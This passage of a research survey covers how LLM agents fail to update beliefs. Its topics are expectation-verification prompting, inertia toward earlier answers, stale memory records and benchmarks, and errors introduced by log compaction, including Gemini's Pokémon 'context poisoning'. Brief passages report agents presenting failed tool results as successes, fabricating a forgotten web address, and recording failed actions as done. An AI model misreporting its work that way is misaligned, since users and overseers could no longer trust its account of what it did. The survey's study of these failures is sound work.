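The reasoning behind the method depends on the order of the first two steps. If an agent commits to a prediction before it sees the result, any mismatch should stand out. But the published formula for the estimate is

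Eₜ ~ π(· | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

which means that the model π writes the estimate Eₜ after reading its previous belief state Bₜ₋₁, its last action aₜ₋₁ and the new observation oₜ. The estimate is supposed to come before that observation. This is not just a slip in the notation, because Wang and colleagues' prompts also show the model the result first and then ask what it had expected to see. The model can therefore make up an expectation that fits. In their own worked example, the estimate says only that the agent went to the coffee table to see whether a knife was there, which predicts nothing.

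Even so, success rates rose in every reported comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with EVU, in settings that were not in the trained models' training data. VirtualHome is another simulator of household activities.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
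| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 20.1 → 33.6 | 8.0 → 25.6 | 11.2 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

For DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest of these models, EVU improved on ReAct by 0.7 to 3.1 points on each of six test sets, including those with familiar settings. Each set has 125 to 161 tasks, so the gains amount to roughly one to five extra tasks per set. Any one gain could be due to chance, but EVU scored higher on all six sets, so the effect is probably real but small.

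EVU raised DeepSeek's scores more, by 4.3 to 8.0 points, when the agent otherwise wrote no thoughts. But these scores were never higher than those of ordinary ReAct without EVU. For a capable model, free-form thoughts seem to provide much of the same benefit as EVU.

The largest gain was 31.6 points, by the 3-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, but that model started from a very low base. Even with EVU, the imitation-trained model completed fewer of these tasks (45.3%) than the same model did after reinforcement learning without EVU (52.8%).

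### Which part of the method helps

EVU also shortens the model's input. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average input fell from 1,213 to 893 tokens per turn, while the average output rose from 41 to 153. A shorter prompt might help a small model whether or not the model compares expectations with observations.

Wang and colleagues tested this with MEM1, a method that compresses the history into a running summary but has no estimate or verification step. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, MEM1 completed 64.9%, EVU completed 70.8%, and the reinforcement-trained model without either method completed 52.8%. They conclude that managing the context is not enough. But if MEM1 used the same model and training, as the matching EVU score suggests, summarising alone achieved about two-thirds of EVU's 18-point gain.

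More reasoning does not explain the rest of EVU's improvement. When DeepSeek reflected several times before acting in ALFWorld, it used more reasoning tokens than with EVU (153 against 138) but completed fewer tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). The extra reflection also did not improve on ordinary ReAct.

Wang and colleagues also compared EVU with four simpler variants, in which the agent, before acting, wrote a belief state directly, repeated the latest observation, reflected on its progress toward the goal, or predicted the result of a possible next action. Most of these did better than writing nothing extra, and EVU did best. Repeating the observation is the most useful comparison because it draws attention to the new evidence without mentioning an expectation. EVU's advantage over it suggests that checking the observation against an expectation helps, though a better prompt or summary could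 also have contributed.

Probing the agent partway through EVU gives some idea of when the correction happens. On the original cases of neglect, A began below zero, rose after the estimate, crossed zero after the verification and rose most after the update. The rise after the estimate is odd, because in the earlier experiment the expectation the agent formed before the result arrived took it further from the truth. One would expect such a rise if the model had already seen the answer. The large rise after the update is less surprising, since by then the model has written the correct fact into the text it is reading.

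The method also assumes that the observation is right. Wang and colleagues warn that belief updates may become unstable when feedback is noisy or ambiguous.

### Inertia toward the model's own earlier reasoning

A model can also keep relying on its own earlier replies after the user adds or corrects information. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models problems, mostly in mathematics, over several turns. The user either supplied the conditions one at a time or started with wrong conditions and later corrected them. They then examined wrong final answers to problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to the model's earlier replies rather than to new mistakes in the last turn.

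The final answer usually resembled the previous reply closely, about as much in conversations that ended badly as in those that ended well. The models seem to have built on their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound. This is similar to the failed updates after explicit corrections in BeliefTrack, but differs from a wrong expectation about what is on a table. It may also be a risk for EVU, because the belief state the agent carries forward is its own earlier text.

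Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for replies it would have been likely to give if it had received all the information in one message. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after corrections rose from 66.9% to 82.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same conversations reached 83.6%, so the second reward wasn't necessary for handling corrections, although it did help when the user supplied conditions gradually.

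### Stronger models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, measured belief inertia in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explored three connected rooms with 12 objects and wrote down a map. The experimenters then moved or turned four of the objects, and the model explored again and revised its map. For an object that had moved, the inertia score is

cos θ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

The angle θ is measured between two arrows that start at the object's true new position, one pointing to where the model previously placed the object and the other to where the model places it now. The distance between the model's old and new answers is d, and σ is the typical size of its errors for objects that had not moved. If a cup has moved across the room but the model shifts it only slightly from its old place, the arrows point the same way and the score is close to 1. If the model's errors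 have no particular direction, the scores average about zero.

When the models explored through text, the average scores were 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Gemini 3 Pro, and both identified nearly all the changes. When they explored through images, the scores rose to 0.35 and 0.14, and the models left the recorded direction of 69% and 51% of the turned objects unchanged, compared with 8% or less in text. Much of this is probably a failure of perception, since the models recognised the direction of objects they were seeing for the first time only 34% and 44% of the time.

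Belief inertia about simple facts therefore seems mild in strong models that read clear text, but such models can still fail to use evidence in harder work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight areas of science. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. The agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26% of the runs. The 68% may include harmless cases, since the rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where the agent may not need to respond to every result.

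In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a more controlled test on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. They gave agents multiple-choice questions about data on individual cells, then edited the data files so that the evidence pointed to a different answer. The three Claude models followed the altered evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The smaller Haiku 4.5 followed the evidence in 72% of runs, compared with 59% for the more capable Opus 5.5.

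Keeping the old answer isn't always a mistake, since a careful scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology. But in most of the runs that kept it, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed the evidence only slightly more often, 67% of the time, when the altered data looked biologically ordinary. Some of the agents that kept the old answer probably noticed a problem and answered from memory anyway. Agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the old one, compared with 84% of the runs that switched.

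Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge influenced the agents by replacing gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents then followed the altered evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, while their accuracy on the original data barely changed. So the agents could already analyse the data, and what they knew about the genes had probably kept them from following it. The codes also remove other clues, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Hiding names is also impractical for most agents, since an agent looking for a knife has to know which object is the knife.

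## Stale beliefs: records that were true and no longer are

An agent looks in a kitchen drawer, sees a pair of scissors and notes where they are. An hour later, someone takes the scissors to the study. The agent can still recall its note word for word, but its belief about the scissors is now *stale*, meaning it was true when the agent formed it but is now false.

An agent with perfect recall can still hold stale beliefs, because a note records only how things stood when the agent wrote it. A model may also rely on old evidence when newer evidence is in its prompt. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions about long conversations, with all the relevant evidence in the prompt. The model got 36 wrong, and judge models from two families agreed that in 16 of these it had used an outdated or incomplete version of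 the facts. The true number may be lower, since human annotators identified this fault less often than the judges did.

An outdated note is still good evidence about the past. *PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated memories, allows an agent to use such a note to answer a question about how things used to be, and scores this as an error only if the agent presents the old fact as current.

### What an agent can assume has stayed the same

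An agent can't recheck everything after every step, so it has to assume that most of the world hasn't changed. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty this causes in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They tried to prove in formal logic that one person could phone another by looking up the number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

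McCarthy and Hayes's logic needed a separate statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With m facts and n actions, there could be as many as m × n of these statements, so describing a house with 500 facts and 20 actions might take up to 10,000. They called this the *frame problem*. Philosophers later used the name for the broader question of how an agent can know what to treat as unchanged without considering every fact in turn.

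STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, gives each action an *add list* of facts it makes true and a *delete list* of facts it makes false. The program treats every other fact as unchanged. The action of taking the scissors from the drawer has "the scissors are in the drawer" on its delete list and "the agent is holding the scissors" on its add list. Neither list mentions the lamp, so the program keeps its existing record of the lamp.

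This works only if the lists are complete and nothing but the agent changes the world. If the spare key is inside a toolbox in the cellar, and the agent carries the toolbox to the shed, a delete list that mentions only the toolbox will leave the key recorded as being in the cellar. The lists also don't help if someone else moves the scissors. A language-model agent usually has no such lists, so the model has to work out which earlier lines of the log each new line cancels.

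### How a record goes out of date

| | Earlier note | Later observation | What the agent has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit replacement | The scissors are in the drawer | "The scissors are no longer in the drawer. They are in the study." | Nothing more |
| Implicit replacement | The scissors are in the drawer | "On the study desk you see the scissors." | The house has one pair, which can't be in two places |
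| Knock-on invalidation | The spare key is in the cellar | "You carry the toolbox to the shed." | The key was in the toolbox |

Whether a new note implicitly replaces an old one depends on the kind of fact. A pair of scissors can only be in one place, so a new location replaces the old one. But if one note lists tea among a person's favourite drinks and a later note lists coffee, both can be right. A knock-on invalidation is harder to notice because the new message doesn't mention the key.

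Common memory systems revise their notes only when new information comes in, a weakness that *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) calls *trigger blindness*. If someone changes a database without notifying the agent, the old note stays in memory and still comes up in searches. Better rules for handling conflicting notes can't fix this, because the agent has only the old note.

Past success with a tool can make silent changes to it more dangerous. In tests of six models, *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents stopped checking the results of a tool that had worked for them. After the tool changed silently, they reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents that had never used the tool.

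An agent's confidence in an unchecked record should therefore fall over time, as it did for the door the agent never rechecked. *ERRAND* (2026) uses a model in which the probability that an unchecked record is wrong approaches λ ÷ (λ + μ), where the fact stops being true at rate λ and becomes true again at rate μ.

### STALE: noticing a change and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests implicit replacements and knock-on invalidations in conversations between a user and an assistant. Each of its 400 scenarios has an earlier statement and a later one that undermines it without contradicting it outright. A language model wrote the pairs, another model rejected the obvious ones, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. Both statements appear in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled out with unrelated conversations.

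In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. STALE asks three types of question about each scenario:

- *State resolution* asks directly about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted, such as by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
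- *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither statement but has an answer that depends on the change, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted. The judge agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time.

| | Notices: implicit replacement | Notices: knock-on | Rejects premise: implicit replacement | Rejects premise: knock-on | Adapts plan: implicit replacement | Adapts plan: knock-on | Overall |
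|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models without an added memory system. When asked directly, it identified 92% of the implicit replacements, but it rejected only 30% of the questions that presupposed the old state. So in at least 62% of these scenarios, it could identify the change but still accepted the outdated premise. Newer models may do better.

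Some of this gap probably comes from the wording. Asking whether the user *still* cycles hints that something may have changed, while the premise question implies that the user still does. The premise is also some evidence that the user cycles now. If a user who broke a leg months ago now mentions riding every day, the leg may have healed, and an assistant that follows a rule of believing the latest statement would accept the premise. But an assistant that had noticed the injury should at least mention it.

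Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models. They found clear links from the question to both relevant conversations, but much weaker links from the newer conversation to the older one. This fits the evidence from the boxes task that models gather the relevant phrases once they know what to look up. If models compare old and new facts only after a question arrives, a question that assumes the old fact could easily steer them toward it, though the attention patterns don't prove that this is the cause.

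### Does a scorpion in a boot mean that the user has moved?

STALE's definition requires the later statement, combined with ordinary knowledge, to imply that the old belief is false. Some of its scenarios don't clearly meet this standard. In one, a user who has grown accustomed to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames relentless dry heat for driving it indoors. The benchmark treats this as implying that the user no longer lives in Portland.

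The scorpion is good evidence that the user is somewhere hot and dry, but they might be on holiday or working away from home for a month. A careful assistant would therefore lower its confidence in the Portland address without deleting it. The evidence of a move is stronger in another example, where a user who lived in Seattle signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland, though that user could still be renting a second home.

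Doubtful labels make the absolute scores hard to interpret, especially for knock-on changes, but they don't explain the gap between 92% and 30%, because both figures come from the same scenarios and labels.

STALE is also about people, so the assistant can't check the facts by looking, just as it can't in Yang and colleagues' cases of conflicting notes. The results therefore show how models reason about changes they hear of indirectly, but they are weaker evidence of how often an agent in a house would form a false belief.

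### Marking records stale when new evidence arrives

Adding an ordinary memory system helped little on STALE. LightMem, the best of the five that Chao and colleagues tested, scored 17.8% overall. When a new statement undermined an old one, LightMem's search found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. The rest stayed in the store alongside the new statements. When a question was directly about the old belief, the old evidence ranked first 88.2% of the time.

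CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, tries to settle the matter before anyone asks a question:

1. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation.
2. It searches for old entries that the changes might affect. The search covers entries about the same subject, entries in related categories (a change in health may affect travel, for example), and a few others from the whole store.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
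4. When a question arrives, the model answers from the active entries. It treats stale entries as history and doesn't fall back on an old value where the current one is unknown.

The "unknown" option is useful for the broken leg, which makes cycling unlikely but doesn't reveal how the user now gets to work.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini's 55.2%. Most of its lead over Gemini comes from rejecting false premises. On questions that required using the new state without prompting, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, while Gemini scored 71% and 55%. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model, which may partly explain the lower scores, but marking an entry as stale doesn't guarantee that the agent will plan sensibly without it.

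Every STALE scenario contains a change, so STALE doesn't penalize a memory system for discarding old beliefs too readily. StateMemBench, from Fan and colleagues, tests for this by including cases in which the old answer is still correct. It also states every dependency explicitly, so the model doesn't have to guess, for example, that the number of outside annotators a project needs depends on the size of its team.

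The paper's own memory system, StateMem, records these dependencies as links. When a fact changes, a simple program follows the links and flags everything that depended on it for rechecking. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.9% when the same model had the full transcript. Most of the improvement came from marking replaced facts as inactive. The links helped with some indirect changes, but in long conversations they lowered the score by 12.5 points on cases where the old answer was still right. Removing the links raised the overall score slightly, to 37.3%, but with a smaller Qwen model it lowered the score slightly, from 23.3% to 22.2%.

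### What memory stores do with old facts

Many agents keep notes in a store outside the context window and retrieve the ones most similar in meaning to the current question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows why this method can retrieve outdated notes. Suppose a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about which team the cyclist rides for now matches both statements about equally well. Across 468 facts that had changed in this way, a store that kept every statement ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time.

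When a fact changes, a store can handle the old statement in three main ways. It can append the new statement and leave the old one alone, overwrite the old one, or keep both and record when each was valid. Murshed tested several systems on 150 facts, using Qwen2.5-14B to answer from the five statements each system returned.

| Memory system | What happens to the old fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
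| Plain similarity search | It stays in the store unmarked | 57.3% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | It stays, because the default process only adds | 62.7% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | A model chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing | 72.0% |
| Graphiti, as installed | The system marks it invalid, but the search ignores the mark | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, with valid facts first | The system marks it invalid and ranks it lower | 89.3% |
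| Overwriting with perfect matching | The new fact replaces it | 100% |

In the published design of Mem0, a popular memory system, a language model compares each new statement with similar old ones. The older version did this, but the newer version doesn't by default, so it kept both statements about Sagan and ranked the outdated one first. Graphiti, which uses the same design as the memory service Zep, detected 157 of 179 replacements but still returned the old facts. A system's description is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will read. These tests used one answering model and a small set of public facts, so the differences in behaviour matter more than the exact percentages.

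"Perfect matching" in the last row means that the experimenter told the system which statements were about the same fact. In practice, working out which statements belong together is the hard part of overwriting. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a store that matched statements by similarity ranked the current fact first only 51.3% of the time, down from 85.9% with full names.

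Asking a language model to do the matching didn't solve the problem. GLM-4.6 split 27.6% of the facts across several entries even with full names, and 52.4% with short ones. An agent in a house could similarly create separate entries for "the drawer by the sink" and "the top kitchen drawer" when they are the same drawer.

### What one obsolete statement does to an answer

In October 2026, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues measured the effect of a single outdated statement (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, 2026). They used MemoryAgentBench, a memory benchmark that includes a task with numbered facts, where higher-numbered facts replace lower-numbered ones. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model four statements. In one condition, these were the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

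Without the obsolete statement, both models answered every question correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. The prompt still contained the correct statement, and the instructions explained that higher numbers were newer. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

Age may not be the only reason. The benchmark's updates are invented, and the values they replace are often true in the real world. One sequence names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training as well as on the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing the order to separate the two effects. They also ran Qwen3 with its reasoning turned off.

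Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the latest statement was present every time.

Murshed found an even larger effect by comparing two stores on 468 questions. Both stores returned the same statement first for each question, and that statement was the current one in 98.9% of cases. One store had deleted the old versions, while the other returned them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the first store and 32.7% with the second. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%.

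This was partly a problem of missing information, because the models had no dates. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% with both stores, and GLM-4.6's gap shrank to 1.5 points. Dates are a simple remedy if the store keeps them and they are correct, but neither version of Mem0 returned them.

Tool-using agents can also ignore current information in their notes. In one set of difficult tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved notes that included the latest value in 55 episodes but acted on that value in only 30 of them.

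### When memory is worse than none

An agent can do worse with outdated notes than with no memory, because it may follow them. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks for which the previously correct tool stopped working and a different one became correct. After the change, agents with append-only memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory.

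A simple inequality explains how this can happen. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves the old value, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit of any notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

For example, if an agent retrieves the old value 80% of the time and follows it half of those times, its other notes have to raise its success rate by at least 40 percentage points to compensate.

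Keeping only the latest record was no better, also scoring 21.0%. In this simulation, the store saved a new record only after a success, and an agent that keeps trying the old tool may never have one. TEPA instead counts results for and against each record. Its estimate that a record is still valid is

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of results that support the record and f is the number that conflict with it. TEPA moves the record to an archive if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. A record with ten successes behind it would need 25 conflicting results to fail the long-run test, so the rule about recent results probably does most of the work. TEPA succeeded 95.0% of the time after the reversal.

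Fixed programs chose the actions and no language model took part, so these figures describe rules for managing memory. When Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer questions from MemoryAgentBench, TEPA and keeping only the latest fact both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. Some of their simulated tasks also required little use of memory. In a test where user preferences changed, the version of TEPA designed for it did no better overall than having no memory.

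Memory that the agent can revise sometimes helps after a change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro editable tables of what each tool did, which reduced its average number of actions from 154.9 to 139.9 when the tools' functions changed. The agent still had to call a changed tool to discover the change.

### The cost of replacing old facts

A store that readily overwrites its records gets rid of stale facts, but it also accepts reports that are late or false. For example, if an older message that the scissors are in the drawer arrives after a newer one that they are in the study, a store that keeps whatever arrived last will again list them in the drawer.

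Murshed simulated late reports by delivering the outdated statement last for some of the facts. With no late reports, one overwriting store ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time. This fell to 87.5% when a tenth of the facts had a late report and to 48.6% when half did. The store had deleted the correct version of essentially every fact whose outdated report came last, so it gave no sign of a conflict.

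Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date kept the score at 97.2%. But this rule depends on correct dates, and the score fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled them. The rule also doesn't protect against a false report that really is the newest.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested agent memory in 56 short episodes. Some required the memory system to accept a valid update, and others required it to keep the old fact despite a rumour, a weak challenge or a mistaken remark. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in each kind of episode.

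| Memory system | Valid update | Unreliable report |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 |
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 |

Accepting updates doesn't always mean accepting false reports. Cognee is more cautious than A-MEM, but they both do well on the two kinds of episode, while Mem0 does badly on both. The questions also covered earlier values and where information came from, so a system that loses these details scores poorly on both kinds.

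Recording the source of a report is especially important, because an agent can't discount a rumour if its note doesn't identify it as one. Among the errors on questions about sources, Ding and Wu found 20 cases in which Mem0's retrieved notes no longer contained the source, compared with two for A-MEM. But A-MEM's good result may not extend to implied changes. It scored only 5.1% on STALE, the lowest of the five existing memory systems, although a weaker model was answering the questions.

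Frequent rewriting can also damage facts that nobody has contradicted. *AtomMem* (2026) compared rewriting a note whenever new information concerned the same item with rewriting it only after a conflict. Rewriting more often gave worse answers, with 959 changes against 301. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points higher on puzzles when it was not allowed to rewrite its existing notes.

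A rewrite may also correct only part of a note. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly placed the agent in a bathroom and recorded that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then saw that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the memory corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, which remained even after the agent had seen the empty pot several more times.

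Old records can still be useful. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents whose memory could only grow with agents that rewrote their memory at each step. After the environment rejected an action, the agents that kept everything repeated it 1.29 times on average, while those that rewrote their memory repeated it 1.95 times. Marking old facts as out of date instead of deleting them avoids much of this loss and lets the agent recover if the newer report turns out to be wrong. In Murshed's tests, marking gave the same accuracy as overwriting when the matching was good, but the store held about twice as many statements.

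### Memory shared among agents

When several agents share one store, a stale note by any of them can mislead the rest. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, give the example of one agent recording a new approval policy from an official document while another records the old policy from an outdated note. Their system marks every item as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A version for tracking software projects compares the strength of the evidence first and uses recency only to break ties, so a person's note doesn't replace a fact taken from the code just because the note is newer.

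On 75 questions with conflicting sources, LatticeMind answered 97% correctly using Qwen3-Max. The best of the methods that combine agents' answers, such as voting or debate, scored 61%, and a single agent reading all the evidence scored 63%. The sources had neutral labels, so the model couldn't just pick the one called "authoritative". This is good evidence that the system can choose between conflicting claims, but the test didn't require it to notice that a fact had expired when no new report contradicted it.

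In *Not All Memories Are Equal*, Shi, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe HiCoMER, a system that separates team records, such as decisions and protocols, from individual members' notes and gives the team records priority. If the team bans a compound because it is toxic, the system revises older laboratory notes that recommend it and keeps the original text as history. Shi and colleagues tested HiCoMER on biomedical records with 621 planted conflicts and report that it retrieved fewer outdated notes than the other methods they tried.

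Giving the team's record priority over individual notes makes sense for a decision such as banning a compound, which the team has the authority to make. It is riskier for a fact about the world. If the shared record lists the garden door as open and one robot has just found it shut, revising the robot's note to match the record would replace the only current observation with a stale one.

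## Forgotten and misremembered actions in long tasks

An agent can also be wrong about its own past actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to close up a house for the winter, and the agent types "lock shed" at step 12. At step 300, it has to decide whether the job is done. By then, its record of step 12 may have failed in any of four ways.

| What happened to the record | What the agent can read at step 300 | Would a larger context window help? |
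|---|---|---|
| The line fell out of the context window | Nothing about the shed | Yes |
| A summary replaced the log and left the line out | "Dealt with the garden" | Yes, if the agent then needs no summary |
| The line is still in the log, but the model doesn't use it | "You lock the shed", among 300 steps | No |
| The command failed, but the agent recorded a success | "Shed locked", in its own notes | No |

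In the first three cases, the agent may go back and lock the shed again, which wastes a few steps. Repeating a forgotten action is more serious if the action was paying a bill. In the last case, the shed stays open, and nothing in the notes gives the agent a reason to go back.

### What summaries leave out

Software can keep a long log within the context window by cutting off the oldest part, or by *compaction*, in which a language model writes a summary to replace the log. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent usually pauses while the model writes the summary, then continues from it. Agent systems usually do this well before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

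The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the most recent turns word for word, so the actions most at risk of being lost are old ones that still matter. If the summary omits a failed command or an important file path, the agent's next actions may achieve nothing, even if the model otherwise acts well.

An agent may also make up information it has forgotten. *HalluClear* (2026) describes an agent that operated a computer through its screen and had copied a web address. The summary of its history didn't include the address, and instead of pasting it, the agent made up a different one.

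*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests compaction by taking long runs in which an agent succeeded, summarising the log partway through, and having the agent continue from the summary. The summaries omitted some of the task's state and distorted some of it, and agents that had lost information often repeated work until their budget ran out. Some failures in a test like this could be due to chance, since an agent that succeeded once may fail a second time even with its full log.

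Keeping the full log can help a lot. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) compared four agents on six text games of up to 500 steps. The agent that kept its whole history came first in all six and completed 47.7% of the main quest stages on average. The next best, which kept a short recent history and searched a store for the rest, completed 30.0%. Across five of the games, the full-history agent used about 51,600 tokens per step, while the others used 2,500 to 3,400.

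In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), agents play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and can carry specific information past a compaction only in their own notes. Only the Claude Fable models did significantly better when compaction happened later and they kept more history. Something other than the loss of old text evidently limited the other models.

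### How a false line becomes a fact

Summaries can also preserve a mistake. As *RECAP* (2026) describes, each new summary takes the previous one as part of its input. In the house, this could happen as follows:

1. The agent types "lock shed", and the game replies "You don't have the key."
2. The agent overlooks the reply and writes, "The shed is locked. Next, the windows."
3. The software compacts the log. The summary keeps "Shed locked" and drops the game's reply.
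4. The next summary copies the line from the previous one.
5. The agent hears a door banging. Since its summary lists the shed as locked, it concludes that the noise comes from next door, and records that too.
6. The following summary contains a locked shed and a banging door next door, which seem to support each other.

After the third step, the agent can't find the error by rereading its notes, because the game's reply was the only evidence against them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes the same objection to summaries in general, arguing that errors aren't visible in the compacted text and that ordinary prose doesn't preserve the source of each claim.

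An agent that can't tell where a claim came from may also count it more than once. Suppose it initially thinks a shed is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and its notes are right 80% of the time. One note reading "locked" should raise the probability that the shed is locked to 80%. If the agent treats a copy of that note in the next summary as independent evidence, the probability rises to 94%, and a second copy raises it to 98%. The correct figure is still 80%, because both copies come from the same note. Language models may not add up evidence in exactly this way, but they can't tell a copy from a new report when a summary omits its sources.

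*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looked for unsupported claims in real summaries. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it collected from widely used agent systems call for decisions and next steps as well as facts. In summaries from one popular system, 67.7% of the pending work listed had no source in anything the environment had returned. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure was traced to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary.

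Both figures sound worse than they are. A plan to check the windows is the agent's own idea, so it doesn't need a source in the environment, and agents that succeed presumably also follow their summaries most of the time. But after compaction, the agent can't tell a plan it made up from a requirement it discovered, and it may carry out a bad idea long after the reasons for it have disappeared. The paper's proposed method removes unsupported entries from the summary before the agent continues.

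### False statements in a game of Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes false statements of this kind in a very long run. In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the 1990s video game Pokémon Blue on a live stream. Zhang's software translated much of the game's state into text and stored a map of every place the agent had explored. It summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a list of goals.

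The report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where misinformation about the game got into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. The misinformation could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. At one point it planned to walk into a house and out again in case that made a guard move.

Another guard in the game is thirsty, and the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine to get past. In later remakes the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The model became convinced several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

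This belief came from the model's training, not from a misremembered action. But the case shows why an agent can pursue a false goal for so long. Failing to find the tea in one town is only weak evidence that there is none, and the agent can always look somewhere else.

A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations, but it sometimes caused fixations itself. It read the same context as the player, so it had little independent evidence for correcting the player's mistakes.

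The agent still finished the game, after 813 hours. A second run took 406.5 hours. Its prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which avoided several false beliefs but may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. The second run also used a newer version of the model, and software that Zhang had finished developing, so the faster time can't be attributed to the prompt alone. The report gives examples of context poisoning but no count, so it is hard to know how much time it added to the runs.

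### Misremembering with the whole log available

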